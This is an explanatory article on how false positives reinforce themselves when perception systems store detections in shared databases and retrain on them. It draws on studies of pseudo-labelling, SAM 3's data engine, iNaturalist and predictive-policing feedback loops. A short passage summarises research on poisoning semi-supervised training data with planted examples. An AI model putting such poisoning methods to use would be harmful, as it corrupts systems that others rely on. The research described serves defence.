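# How false positives reinforce themselves in the shared databases of machine perception

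## What the loop is and what it needs

A false-positive loop is a cycle in which a machine detects something that is not there, a shared database stores the detection, and later machines that rely on the database become more likely to make the same mistake and store it again. The machines are perception systems, such as cameras that find pedestrians, radar that finds obstacles and software that matches faces. The database may be a training set (the examples engineers use to build the next version of a detector), a map, a gallery of known faces or a memory of past cases.

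Machine learning has a wider term for such cycles, "feedback loop", which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a situation in which a model's predictions influence the training data of the same model or another one. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn that the output of large general-purpose models ends up in public data repositories and then in the training data of later models, so errors could compound from one generation to the next. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

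### The five steps

Suppose a car in a fleet drives past a bus shelter late on a sunny afternoon. Its detector mistakes the shelter's long, upright shadow on the verge for a pedestrian, and the car uploads the detection to the fleet operator's database. Some weeks later, the operator trains a new detector on everything the fleet has uploaded, or the cars start checking the database while driving to see where earlier cars reported pedestrians. On another sunny afternoon, a second car passes the shelter, reports a pedestrian and uploads the detection.

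The case is invented, but shadows are a plausible cause. *Spatially Selective Self-Training for Unsupervised Building Change Detection* (2026) lists shadows, lighting, season and misaligned images among the reasons two satellite images of the same place differ when no building has changed.

The loop has five steps: detect, write, store, learn or consult, and detect again. An error must get through all five to complete the loop, and it can fail at any of them.

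The loop breaks at the detection step if the car has a second sensor that shadows do not affect. A lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, would find flat ground where the camera detected a pedestrian, and the car could discard the false detection before uploading anything.

A rule determines what may be written to the database, and a strict rule keeps the shadow out. Tesla announced such a rule for a real fleet database. Fortune (2016) reported that all Tesla cars would upload radar observations to a central database, from which the company would build a "whitelist" of road signs, bridges and other objects that could appear as threats on radar but are safe. According to the announcement as worded in Gizmodo Australia, an object joins the list only if several cars drive safely past it. When a car passes under a bridge unharmed, it provides evidence about the bridge that did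 not come from a radar detector. This evidence is independent, meaning that neither the database nor the models trained on it have influenced it. Most ways to stop a loop are ways of getting independent evidence.

The loop works only if the shadow stays in the database until somebody uses it. Expiry dates and human review both make that less likely. Mapillary's *Human in the Loop* (2017) describes how a company that builds map data from street photographs could have its contributors do this review. They would point out false detections or mark objects by hand, and their corrections would improve both the detection models and the map.

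The fourth step happens only if engineers train on the database or cars query it. Otherwise, the phantom pedestrians stored there cannot cause new ones. The last step requires the stored entry to influence a new detection strongly enough to change the result. If the second car passes at noon, when the shelter casts little shadow, its detector may well report an empty verge whatever the database contains, in which case no second false entry is added.

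### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.7, a shadow that scores 0.72 as a pedestrian is reported as one. As Google points out, a person chooses the threshold rather than the model learning it in training. A false positive is a yes where the truth is no, and a false negative, or miss, is a no where the truth is yes. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false positives. *Shared Perception for Autonomous Systems* (Viggh, Shah and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot in an urban war zone, where any person it fails to notice may be a threat. Designers of such a robot have good reason to set the threshold low, but doing so sends more false positives to any database that stores the results.

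Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The glossary's example of a tumour classifier shows why precision matters most for a database of detections. The classifier finds 18 of 19 tumours, a recall of about 95 per cent, and wrongly flags 6 of 458 healthy cases, a false positive rate of only 1.3 per cent. But in a database that kept only the positive findings, 6 of the 24 entries, or a quarter, would be wrong, because healthy cases far outnumber tumours. Empty stretches of roadside outnumber pedestrians in the same way.

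### Two routes back into perception

A stored error can reach later detections through retraining. Retraining a model means running its learning procedure again on newer data, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. If a model assigned the labels in that data and nobody checked them, engineers call them pseudo-labels. The shadow by the bus shelter enters the training set with the pseudo-label "pedestrian", and the new weights make upright shadows score a little higher. This happens only when the operator retrains the model, but it affects every car that runs the new weights, including one in another city at a shelter the fleet has never visited.

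In the other route, the car reads the database while driving and uses the entries to interpret the camera image, without changing the model's weights. The entries usually affect the prior, which is the probability the system assigns to something before it looks at the current sensor data. Suppose a certain blur in the image is twenty times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is there as when the verge is empty. With a prior of one in a thousand, the blur raises the probability of a pedestrian to only about 2 per cent. If earlier detections at the shelter have raised the prior there to one in ten, the same blur raises it to about 69 per cent. The effect is immediate and limited to the places, faces or cases that the entries describe.

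Viggh and colleagues, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, built a system that reads a shared store in this way. They took a three-dimensional model of part of the MIT campus, of the kind that other vehicles and offboard sensors could supply, and ran a standard detector for people and cars on tourist-like photographs of the same streets. To remove false alarms, their filter then discarded detections that the model's geometry ruled out, such as a person whose apparent size placed him behind a solid wall. The filter reads the model but does not write to it, so a loop would require the surviving detections to be added back. An error in the model could also make the filter discard real detections, such as a pedestrian who appears to be behind a wall that does not exist.

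Google's definition of a feedback loop covers only the training route. A fleet that never trained on its own detections would have no feedback loop by that definition, but its cars could still brake at the shelter because a map led them to expect someone there.

### Why more data does not help

Every large training set contains wrong labels, and engineers have long tolerated them. Why should false positives that reinforce themselves be any worse?

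Ordinary label noise is random. If annotators mislabel one shadow in twenty, a detector trains on nineteen correct examples for each wrong one, and collecting ten times as many images preserves that majority. The errors in a loop are systematic, because the detector labels the same kind of shadow, at the same angle and in the same light, as a pedestrian almost every time. Collecting ten times as many images of such shadows then produces ten times as many wrong labels and hardly any correct ones.

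Two experiments with pseudo-labels illustrate the difference. *MiTHras* (2026), a study of dividing cells in microscope images, swapped 165,514 labels, about 9 per cent of its training corpus, and repeated the first stage of training. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, fell only from 0.769 to 0.764 over eight evaluations. But the study corrupted the labels just once and did not use the weakened model to label the next corpus.

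*Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports a similar loop. A detector for driving images learned from labels produced by a running average of its own earlier weights. Performance sometimes rose at first and then fell, even when training had begun with better labels from an outside model. The paper attributes this to confusion between classes, especially rare ones. The detector labelled trucks, buses and motorcycles poorly when it began labelling for itself, and its labels for them got worse as training continued. Keeping only labels with a confidence above 0.8 evidently did not prevent this. The loop ran within a single training run, with no fleet or shared database, so the result is evidence about the mechanism but gives little indication of how fast a real database would degrade.

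The usual remedies for label noise also lose some of their effectiveness. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) describes how networks eventually fit the noise, and a standard remedy in which two networks train side by side and each selects examples with a small loss for the other to train on. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the label, so a small loss suggests that the label is correct. But in a false-positive loop, the wrong label came from a model much like the one being trained. The two models will tend to label the shadow the same way, so the loss will be small and the filter will accept the wrong label.

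### Why false positives persist, and when misses do

Many shared databases record detections but have no way to record absences, so a false positive can persist in a way that a miss does not. A car that misses a real pedestrian uploads nothing, and the next car has its own chance of detecting him. A car that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian uploads a false entry. If ten later cars pass the same spot and correctly detect nobody, they also upload nothing, so the false entry remains uncontradicted. Those ten observations would count only if the database also recorded that a car had checked the spot and found nobody there.

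The asymmetry depends on the kind of data store, and some kinds, such as a training set of whole images, reverse it. Engineers draw boxes around the pedestrians in each frame, and training treats the rest as background, so a pedestrian without a box trains the model to ignore pedestrians. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) tested an automatic method for correcting labels on two public collections of driving images and found that false labels were easier to correct than missing ones were to recover, particularly where objects overlap.

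Tesla's whitelist reverses the asymmetry in another way, because it records what cars can safely ignore. A wrong entry would lead later cars to ignore a real hazard.

Lending is the clearest example of the reverse case, where false negatives persist instead of false positives. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, note that a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. When the model wrongly approves someone, the default enters the data and corrects the model, but nobody finds out when it wrongly refuses someone. Hiring works the same way, and so does predictive policing, where the data contain only crimes from the neighbourhoods that police patrolled. In all three, a positive decision allows people to observe the true outcome. The fleet's database has no such check, because it records the detector's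 own output as the result.

### Where the loop belongs, and why it need not run away

Pagan and his co-authors sort feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. Their five types cover the examples they found in 24 papers.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part next time | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that serves them badly |
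| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system can observe about the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | The data for training or validation | A lender sees repayment only from approved applicants |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

The training route of the false-positive loop is an ML model feedback loop. According to Pagan and colleagues, there is no such loop if examples enter the dataset regardless of the decision, as they would if a fleet uploaded every frame and had people label them all. The training route fits this category a little loosely, because in their examples the decision governs which cases enter the data, but the label comes from the real outcome. In the shadow case the detector supplies the label as well, which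 removes the one correction that the lender could count on. The run-time route comes closest to the feature loop, since an earlier output becomes part of what the next car observes.

Engineers would describe the shadow's cycle as positive feedback. The word carries no approval. It means reinforcement: the loop amplifies the effect of an input on the output, where negative feedback dampens it. People often hear "positive feedback" and imagine growth without end, and here Pagan and colleagues urge caution. Positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects stay strictly proportional to causes. Real systems saturate. Once every car that passes the shelter on a sunny afternoon reports a pedestrian, the error rate there has nowhere left to go. (Whether errors grow, level off or die out depends on quantities that a later section works through.)

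A loop that levels off can still give a bad result. The same authors simulated a recommender system with two groups of users. In their outcome loop, the average prediction errors settled at roughly 0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their feature loop began by underestimating the second group's interests by 0.2, but after 50,000 steps the bias had almost vanished, because each round brought in accurate new information about what users wanted. These are toy models of an imaginary platform, but they show that a loop can correct an error as well as entrench it, depending largely on whether accurate information enters along the way.

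*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reports an argument by the researcher Khritankov that the effects of positive feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for a while. The review concentrates on predictions that change the world. For example, if a hospital model predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors therefore withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, the prediction has made itself true. No later check of the outcome would expose this. The shadow loop's error can still be seen by anyone who goes to the bus shelter, because the verge stays empty however many pedestrians the database comes to hold there.

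## How false positives get into the database

In the tumour example, a quarter of the stored findings were wrong, and that share grows as the thing a detector looks for becomes rarer. Suppose the fleet records a million frames, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent finds the pedestrian in 900 of those frames. It also reports a pedestrian in 0.5 per cent of the other 999,000, which makes 4,995 false detections. If the fleet stores everything its cars report, about 15 per cent of the entries are right.

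The ratio of true to false entries is the product of two fractions:

true entries / false entries = (frames with the object / frames without it) × (recall / false positive rate)

The second fraction describes the detector, and here it is high, at 180. The first is 1/999, so the product is 0.18, or one true entry for every five or six false ones. At this recall, true entries would outnumber false ones only if the false positive rate fell below about 0.09 per cent.

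A stricter threshold can achieve that:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| True detections stored | 900 | 700 |
| False detections stored | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Precision | 15% | about 88% |
| Pedestrians missed | 100 | 300 |

The stricter threshold misses another 200 pedestrians, and they are not a random sample. They are the ones with low scores, who tend to be far away, half hidden behind parked cars or badly lit. A training set built this way contains mostly easy pedestrians, so the next detector gets little practice on the hard ones. (The choice of threshold matters again in the hospital simulations described later.)

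### Why a confidence filter lets confident errors through

Raising the confidence threshold removes detections with middling scores, but it cannot remove an error with a high score, because the score comes from the same weights that made the error. The shadow at the bus shelter is tall, narrow and dark against the verge, like many of the pedestrians in the training set. Whatever leads the detector to report the shadow as a pedestrian also makes its score high.

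The 100 false detections that pass the stricter threshold are therefore the worst ones to keep. They are the shadows and signposts that this detector finds hardest to distinguish from pedestrians, so it is most likely to misclassify them again. After retraining, the same threshold will reject fewer of these errors.

Calibration gives only limited protection against false positives. A detector is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 are right, but that is an average over the data the engineers checked. At bus shelters on sunny afternoons, nearly all the detections scored at 0.9 could be wrong without noticeably changing the average for a whole city.

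A second model can catch some of what a confidence filter misses. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that draws outlines, called masks, around every object in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". The model also scores whether the object appears in the image at all. When the researchers replaced that score with one from a separate model trained on human judgements, the main accuracy measure rose from 54.0 to 61.2. Using another such model to discard bad masks added 1.1 points. Human annotators reached 72.8. The measure counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, so the extra models improved on an existing confidence filter.

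For video, SAM 3 also filters new objects by persistence. It waits about half a second and drops a new object unless the detector has found it in at least half of the frames. This removes detections that flicker but would not remove a shadow, which stays in place for much longer than that.

### Machines that check machine labels

Meta trained the extra models because human checking was slow. In the labelling pipeline, or "data engine", a model first proposes phrases for an image. SAM 3 then draws a mask around each object it matches to a phrase. A checker accepts or rejects each mask, and a second check tests whether the accepted masks cover all the matching objects. If they do not, a person adds, removes or redraws masks.

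At first people did all the checking and produced 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase. The researchers used those human decisions to train a version of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that can also take images, to do the checking. The next phase added 122 million pairs. The researchers retrained SAM 3 on new data six times during that phase and seven times during the one after it. They also built a separate collection of 1.4 billion masks without human involvement. The masks that SAM 3 draws therefore help train its successor. This is the training route of the false-positive loop, with a checker between the detector and the database.

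The AI verifiers averaged 77.7 per cent accuracy in judging masks, against 75.0 per cent for people. In judging whether any object was missing, they reached 81.1 per cent, against 81.8 per cent for people. Carion and colleagues conclude that the verifiers match or surpass human accuracy, which holds on these tests.

But "accuracy" here means agreement with other annotators. For each test item, the researchers used one person's answer to represent human performance and the majority vote of the others as the truth. Both tasks were also multiple-choice, with five or six possible answers, so a single accuracy figure combines several kinds of disagreement. It does not distinguish bad masks that the verifier accepts from good masks that it rejects, and only accepted bad masks add false positives to the database.

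A majority of annotators can also be wrong. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3 per cent of the wildlife images in ImageNet-1k, a widely used training collection, have the wrong label. The rate was 7 per cent for birds and 27 per cent for reptiles. The original annotators were members of the public without special expertise, and adding a few more of them would not have made the lizard identifications reliable. A verifier trained to agree with such people would learn their mistakes.

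Even an imperfect checker makes a large difference, though. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 and its AI verifiers without any data on food and drink. They then made three training sets for that subject from machine-drawn masks: one unchecked, one cleaned by the AI verifiers, and one checked and corrected by people. The unchecked labels improved the model a little. The AI-cleaned labels improved it far more, and they caught up with the human-checked labels as the amount of data grew. That result depended on mixing in an equal share of high-quality general data. Without it, all three sets gave worse results, and the AI-cleaned labels fell further behind the human-checked ones. The experiment covered only one round, so the newly trained model never labelled the next batch.

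The data engine also records absences, which the fleet's database does not. About 88 per cent of the image-phrase pairs in the main collection are negatives, meaning that the phrase names something not in the image. Some are "hard negatives", for which an earlier version of SAM 3 drew a mask anyway. For example, it might outline a Siamese when asked for a tabby cat. A hard negative is a false positive stored with the correct label. When the researchers raised the number of hard negatives per image from none to 30, the score for deciding whether an object was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The score for outlining objects that were present hardly changed.

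AI verifiers make negatives faster to collect. In a test on the food images, replacing human verifiers with AI cut the time to process an absent phrase from 30 seconds to 6, but the time for a phrase that was present only from 207 seconds to 152. Whether a negative is correct now depends on the AI verifier. If SAM 3 outlines the Siamese as a tabby and the verifier agrees, the pair enters the collection as a positive.

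### Robots that grade themselves

Robots that learn from their own attempts depend on a checker in the same way. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge from camera footage whether the robot did what it was told. The database keeps the attempts that pass, and the robot's next version learns to imitate them. A false positive here is a failed attempt recorded as a success.

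The base-rate problem is worst at the start, when the robot is bad at the task. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and that the judge passes 90 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures. The judge is about 95 per cent accurate overall, but it stores 45 real successes and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the attempts the robot learns from are failures. Once half of the attempts succeed, the same judge stores 450 real successes and 25 false ones. These numbers are invented, but for any judge with fixed error rates, the earliest entries are the least reliable, and later versions of the robot build on what it learned from them.

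The error rates can also change. Suppose the judge cannot distinguish a cup on the shelf from one held just in front of the shelf. A robot that learns from the stored attempts will hold the cup there more often, so a larger share of failures will pass even though the judge is the same.

### Looking where something was found before

The arithmetic so far took the number of frames as given, but past detections often determine where a system records next. A fleet operator who wants more pictures of pedestrians might have the cars save extra footage wherever the database lists a pedestrian. The cars would then save more frames of the shadow at the bus shelter, and the detector would produce more false entries even though it had become no worse.

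Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the long-run effect of such collection bias. In their model, a single officer covers two regions, A and B. Each day a program picks one at random, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded in each region, and sends the officer there. Any crime the officer discovers there goes into the record.

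The authors represent the record as an urn of coloured balls, red for region A and black for region B. The colour of the ball drawn determines which region the officer visits. The ball then goes back in, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it. When both regions have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that has nothing to do with crime. That value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour were there at the start. With one of each, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

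With unequal rates, the urn runs away. If a visit to A turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent, the share of B tends to 100 per cent with certainty. The chance of adding a ball for a region is its crime rate multiplied by its current share of the urn, because the officer has to go there to find anything. New balls therefore arrive in the ratio

(balls for A × crime rate of A) : (balls for B × crime rate of B)

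when an accurate record would need them to arrive in the ratio of the crime rates alone. Each ball for B brings more visits to B, and B's slight advantage applies to all of those visits.

The theorem describes the limit, which can take a long time to approach. If we ignore chance, B's count grows as the 1.1th power of A's. If both regions start with 10 records, B has about 20,000 by the time A has 10,000. B then has two-thirds of the total, although its fair share would be 52 per cent.

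The runaway is quicker when the differences are larger. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn on estimates of drug use in Oakland, starting from 609 past incidents in one neighbourhood and 379 in another. Based on the true rates, 56.7 per cent of the police should have gone to the first neighbourhood, but over 1,000 simulated days the share sent there moved towards 100 per cent. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of being removed every round, to imitate the limited memory of commercial software, and the results were similar without this feature.

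Their correction is to discard records in proportion to visits. If the officer goes to A 90 per cent of the time, the program drops 90 per cent of the crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B. In the urn, this means drawing two balls and adding a new one, matching the first, only if their colours differ. The chance of adding a ball for A is then A's share times B's share times A's crime rate. The chance for B is the same two shares times B's crime rate, so new balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates. Survey statisticians get the same effect by giving less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

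The method only filters the input, so it needs no access to the inside of the prediction software. It was tested on a simulation of PredPol, a program that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Without the filter, the program's predictions swung widely from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they fluctuated around the right ratio, though still with a good deal of noise.

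Residents' reports of crime do not depend on where police patrol, at least in the model. Giving these reports half the weight brought the uncorrected urn closer to the true share, but it still settled on a wrong one. The authors suspect that real reports would help less, because they assumed that people everywhere report crime at its true rate.

Officers in the urn model never record a crime that did not happen, so only the counts are wrong. A detector can also report pedestrians who are not there. If a fleet logged how often its cars observed each place, it could apply the same correction, and extra footage from the shelter would no longer inflate the shelter's total. But the correction recovers only the rate at which the detector reports pedestrians there. If the shadow triggers a detection on 11 per cent of visits, the corrected database will show 11 per cent when the correct figure is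 zero.

Data collection can also target errors instead of past finds. Meta's data engine looks for images and phrases that the current SAM 3 handles badly and sends them to human checkers. This counteracts the loop as long as the checkers recognise the failures.

### When people confirm what the machine suggested

Whether human review supplies independent evidence depends on what the reviewers see before they decide. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

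*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested the effect of a model's suggestions on non-expert annotators who classified tweets. Those who saw the suggestions agreed with one another more and were more accurate. The higher agreement is hard to interpret, because people who start from the same suggestion may agree for that reason alone. But the annotators did not always accept the suggestions. In 99 cases they changed the model's label "Comment" to "Unrelated", and the study concluded that they were not especially prone to accepting that kind of error. An annotator may, however, find it easier to reject a wrong label on a tweet than on a blurred shape by the road.

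When Meta's video annotators started from masks proposed by SAM 3, they recorded 1,860 objects and took 40 per cent longer than when they started from the phrase alone, which yielded 1,700. Carion and colleagues attribute the increase to better coverage, since the proposals draw attention to places where an object might be. That is plausible, but the counts cannot show how many of the extra 160 objects people would have accepted without the proposals.

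The strength of the effect depends on how people use the system. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, state that a positive feedback loop occurs when people use a model's predictions heavily and follow them closely. If reviewers accept almost everything, their approval adds almost no information, and the database is nearly the same as one that stores the predictions without review.

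On the website and app iNaturalist, people upload photographs of plants, animals and fungi, a vision model suggests names, and other users confirm or correct them. Once the community agrees on an identification, the record can become "Research Grade". iNaturalist then uses photographs from the site to train the next vision model. Its article *We're now modeling over 80,000 taxa! A conversation with Alex Shepard* acknowledges that the model often makes wrong predictions, describes its predictions as suggestions only, and calls data quality an ongoing challenge.

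A contributor to the forum thread *Don't use computer vision* describes a cycle in which a misidentification leads to a wrong suggestion, which leads to more misidentifications. The contributor adds that for a species with more than 1,000 photographs, adding correct ones may not help much, and it is better to clean up the existing ones. This is because iNaturalist updates its model every month with a new selection of at most 1,000 photographs per species or other group, according to its *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*. If a tenth of a species' photographs are misidentified, about 100 of the 1,000 selected will be too, however many the site holds.

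In a comment on the same page, a user who had identified more than 2,000 records of the orchid *Spathoglottis plicata* reported that the model often suggests this species for other orchids, including some with quite different flowers. The user wondered whether the training photographs already mixed several species. This is one person's experience, and nobody on the page traced the errors to their source.

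iNaturalist combines its vision model with a model of where species occur, which improves accuracy by as much as 20 per cent for some groups. According to a post in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, the suggestions sometimes depend on how often people have recorded a species nearby. Wrong records in a district can therefore make iNaturalist more likely to suggest the same wrong name there, even before the next round of training.

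An iNaturalist experiment in February 2024 estimated that 97 per cent of confirmed ("Research Grade") records were correct, compared with 79 per cent of those still waiting for agreement. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) put the Research Grade figure at 95 per cent that May, by which time the audits had covered 22,000 records, 12,464 of them Research Grade. This is a very good result for a database that anyone can write to, and much better than that for ImageNet's wildlife images. The results suggest that community review removes a large share of the errors.

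The overall average is a poor guide to rare species, for which the audit samples were too small to give a reliable estimate. Base rates also make it likely that a larger share of their records is wrong. Suppose people record a common beetle 100,000 times and a rare lookalike 100 times. If they mistake the common beetle for the rare one once in a thousand times, half of the records under the rare name will be wrong.

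The audits are also not fully independent of the identifications they check. iNaturalist explains that its method assumes the validators' identifications are accurate. The platform sensibly chose validators with a record of identifying the same kinds of organism in the same country, but they worked on the ordinary record pages. Several commented that they had been sent records they had already identified, and one had been sent their own photograph. Staff advised them to skip such records if they still stood by the identification. An error that an experienced user had confirmed before the audit could therefore pass the audit because of that same person's judgement.

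Staff measure the vision model's accuracy by comparing its answers with the community's identifications. If a wrong suggestion has already persuaded the community, a model that repeats it is counted as correct. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* states that the model's accuracy is therefore not comparable with the accuracy of the records, which is judged against experts' identifications.

### Planted examples

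Strangers can also deliberately add false positives to a database that accepts their contributions. They do not need to supply false labels if the system labels new data itself. They can submit examples that the system will mislabel, and it will then add those errors to its own training set.

In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini studied models that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Planted images amounting to 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen target. More accurate learning methods were more vulnerable, so better training alone is unlikely to solve the problem. People also tend to inspect unlabelled data less closely, since they use it to avoid the work of going through it.

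A confidence filter offers little protection against planting, because someone can choose examples that the model mislabels with high confidence. The loop also makes planting more worthwhile. If later models repeat the error and store it, a few examples contributed once can keep adding new instances to the database after the contributor has left. Self-updating face galleries are open to the same kind of interference, as a later section describes.

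An attacker cannot easily use a planted example to fake a real-world event. Under the rule Tesla announced, someone who wanted to add a dangerous object to the company's radar whitelist would have to get several cars to drive past it unharmed.

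## Retraining when models supply part of the labels

The effect of training a model on a false detection depends largely on how many of the other labels came from people and on how the model turns its scores into new labels.

### How a model confirms its own errors

Training on pseudo-labels usually involves two models. Engineers train the first, the teacher, on human-labelled images, then run it over a much larger unlabelled collection. They discard its low-scoring labels, mix the rest with the human labels and train the second model, the student, on the whole set. The student can then serve as the teacher for another round.

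The shadow at the bus shelter scored 0.72, just above the threshold of 0.7, but it enters the training set as "pedestrian" with no record of how narrowly it passed. Training treats the label as certain, so it pushes the student model's score for such shadows towards 1. If that score reaches 0.85, the shadow will pass even a threshold of 0.8 in the next round, although nobody has checked the site again.

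Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term confirmation bias for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network becomes more confident in its wrong predictions and harder to change. They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using 4,000 human labels. After each pass through the data, the network relabelled all the other images. Its error was 11.40 per cent, and fell to 7.16 per cent when they added mixup, a technique that makes a network less confident in any single label by training it on blends of two images and their labels.

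With only 500 human labels, mixup still left an error of 32.10 per cent. The network learned from batches of 100 images, which on average contained about one human label, so it was mostly learning to reproduce its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues therefore put a minimum number of human-labelled images into every batch, repeating them as often as necessary, and this also reduced the bias. With these changes, their method outperformed the leading alternatives of the time. Pseudo-labels can therefore be useful despite confirmation bias, although it can cancel a good part of what the extra images would add.

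Retraining from scratch discards a network's old weights, but the new network can still learn old errors from the labels. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) tested this on three-dimensional heart scans, where the task was to outline the left atrium and only one of the 75 training scans had a human label. Each round trained a new network on the previous round's labels. The labels' overlap with the true outlines, where 100 per cent is a perfect match, rose from 47.3 per cent to 73.5 after one round and 76.7 after two, then stayed at about that level through the eighth. From the third round on, some errors stayed in the same parts of the heart because the labels carried them into each new network.

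The early improvement also depended on a separate, general-purpose medical imaging model, which was used between rounds to measure how similar the scans were to one another. For the most uncertain tenth of the scans, the method replaced the network's labels with a vote among the labels of the five most similar scans. Without this step, accuracy on the test scans stayed at about 45 per cent in every round.

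Updating the teacher more often does not solve the problem either. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) compared update schedules for a detector adapting to new images without human labels. The detector scored 44.0 per cent when the teacher was updated at every training step, 46.2 when it was never updated and 47.4 when it was updated once per pass through the data. A teacher that is never updated cannot pick up its student's mistakes, but its labels cannot improve either. The pattern is not clear-cut, though, because updating the teacher twice per pass gave 45.8, slightly worse than never updating it.

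### False positives from round to round

The heart scans show errors becoming fixed, but the overlap score used to measure them combines false positives with misses. In *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery*, Kim and Moghimi (2026) counted the two separately over ten rounds. Their detector found trees in Google Street View images of Los Angeles. In one version, the detector labelled new images itself, and every detection with a confidence above 0.8 was added to the original human labels in the training set. In a second, people checked the images that contained low-confidence detections. A third combined the two methods. The test images contained 3,791 labelled trees.

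| | Trees found | Trees missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all versions | 2,836 | 955 | 469 |
| Round 10, machine labels only | 2,538 | 1,253 | 369 |
| Round 10, human checks | 3,295 | 496 | 316 |
| Round 10, both | 3,327 | 464 | 303 |

With machine labels only (second row), false positives fell by 21 per cent rather than multiplying, while misses rose by 31 per cent. Both changed because the detector was reporting fewer objects of any kind. Most of the images it labelled had a single box, around the most obvious tree, and training treated every other tree in the picture as background. This made the next detector less likely to report a tree, so fewer of its detections passed the filter. The number of images added per round dropped from nearly 1,000 to about 100.

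But a falling total can hide errors that never go away. When Kim and Moghimi looked through the false positives with confidence above 0.7, they found that the same objects kept appearing across the ten rounds, while borderline errors came and went. Once such an object had passed the filter, all later training treated it as a tree. Across the three versions, typical mistakes included poles with foliage behind them, and one image shows a tree's reflection in a large window. A shared database would pass the confident errors on to other systems.

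The counts are uncertain because the human labels were incomplete. In the version with human checks, about 85 per cent of the confident "false positives" in round ten were real trees that the annotators had missed. The same problem affected all three versions, so some of the 369 are probably trees too.

Papers on other kinds of detection describe the same risk. *Seg2Box* (2025), on 3D object detection, reports that false positives on similar-looking objects are hard to remove with score thresholds and can accumulate over repeated training. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) reports on several attempts at pseudo-labelling marine animals and concludes that pseudo-labels reinforce the teacher's false positives unless the teacher is accurate and well calibrated on the images it labels.

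*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* measures how much harm false labels do in a single round of retraining, using two collections of driving images. Because the true labels were available, the researchers could delete exactly the machine detections that matched no real label.

| | KITTI, 10% human-labelled | BDD100K, 1% human-labelled |
|---|---|---|
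| Machine detections matching no real label | 7.1% | 14.6% |
| Real objects missed | 23.3% | 64.0% |
| Teacher's score | 47.16 | 14.43 |
| Student's score | 48.45 | 13.46 |
| Student's score without the false detections | 48.95 | 13.87 |

Deleting the false detections raised the score by about half a point in each case. On BDD100K, where the student did worse than its teacher, this recovered less than half of the loss. On KITTI, removing errors in the labels of real objects, such as badly fitted boxes, helped far more and raised the score to 52.21. False positives were therefore a fairly small part of the damage in these experiments. But each experiment covers only one round, so it would not show confident errors slowly accumulating.

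### A limit on how far the error can drift

In all these experiments, the supply of human labels affected the outcome. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much it matters over many rounds of retraining. Their example is a photo-sharing site where some users type their own tags and others accept a model's suggestions. The developer later trains the next model on the tagged photos.

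The process starts with a set of human-labelled images and a model trained on them. In each round, people label *m* new images and the current model labels another *k*. All of these join the training set, nothing leaves it, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the whole set:

new training set = old training set + *m* human-labelled images + *k* model-labelled images

Both groups of new images come at random from the same source as the first ones, so only the labels can drift. Taori and Hashimoto track a statistic of those labels and ask how far the model's value for it can move from the true value. For the fleet of cars, a natural choice is the share of images labelled "pedestrian present".

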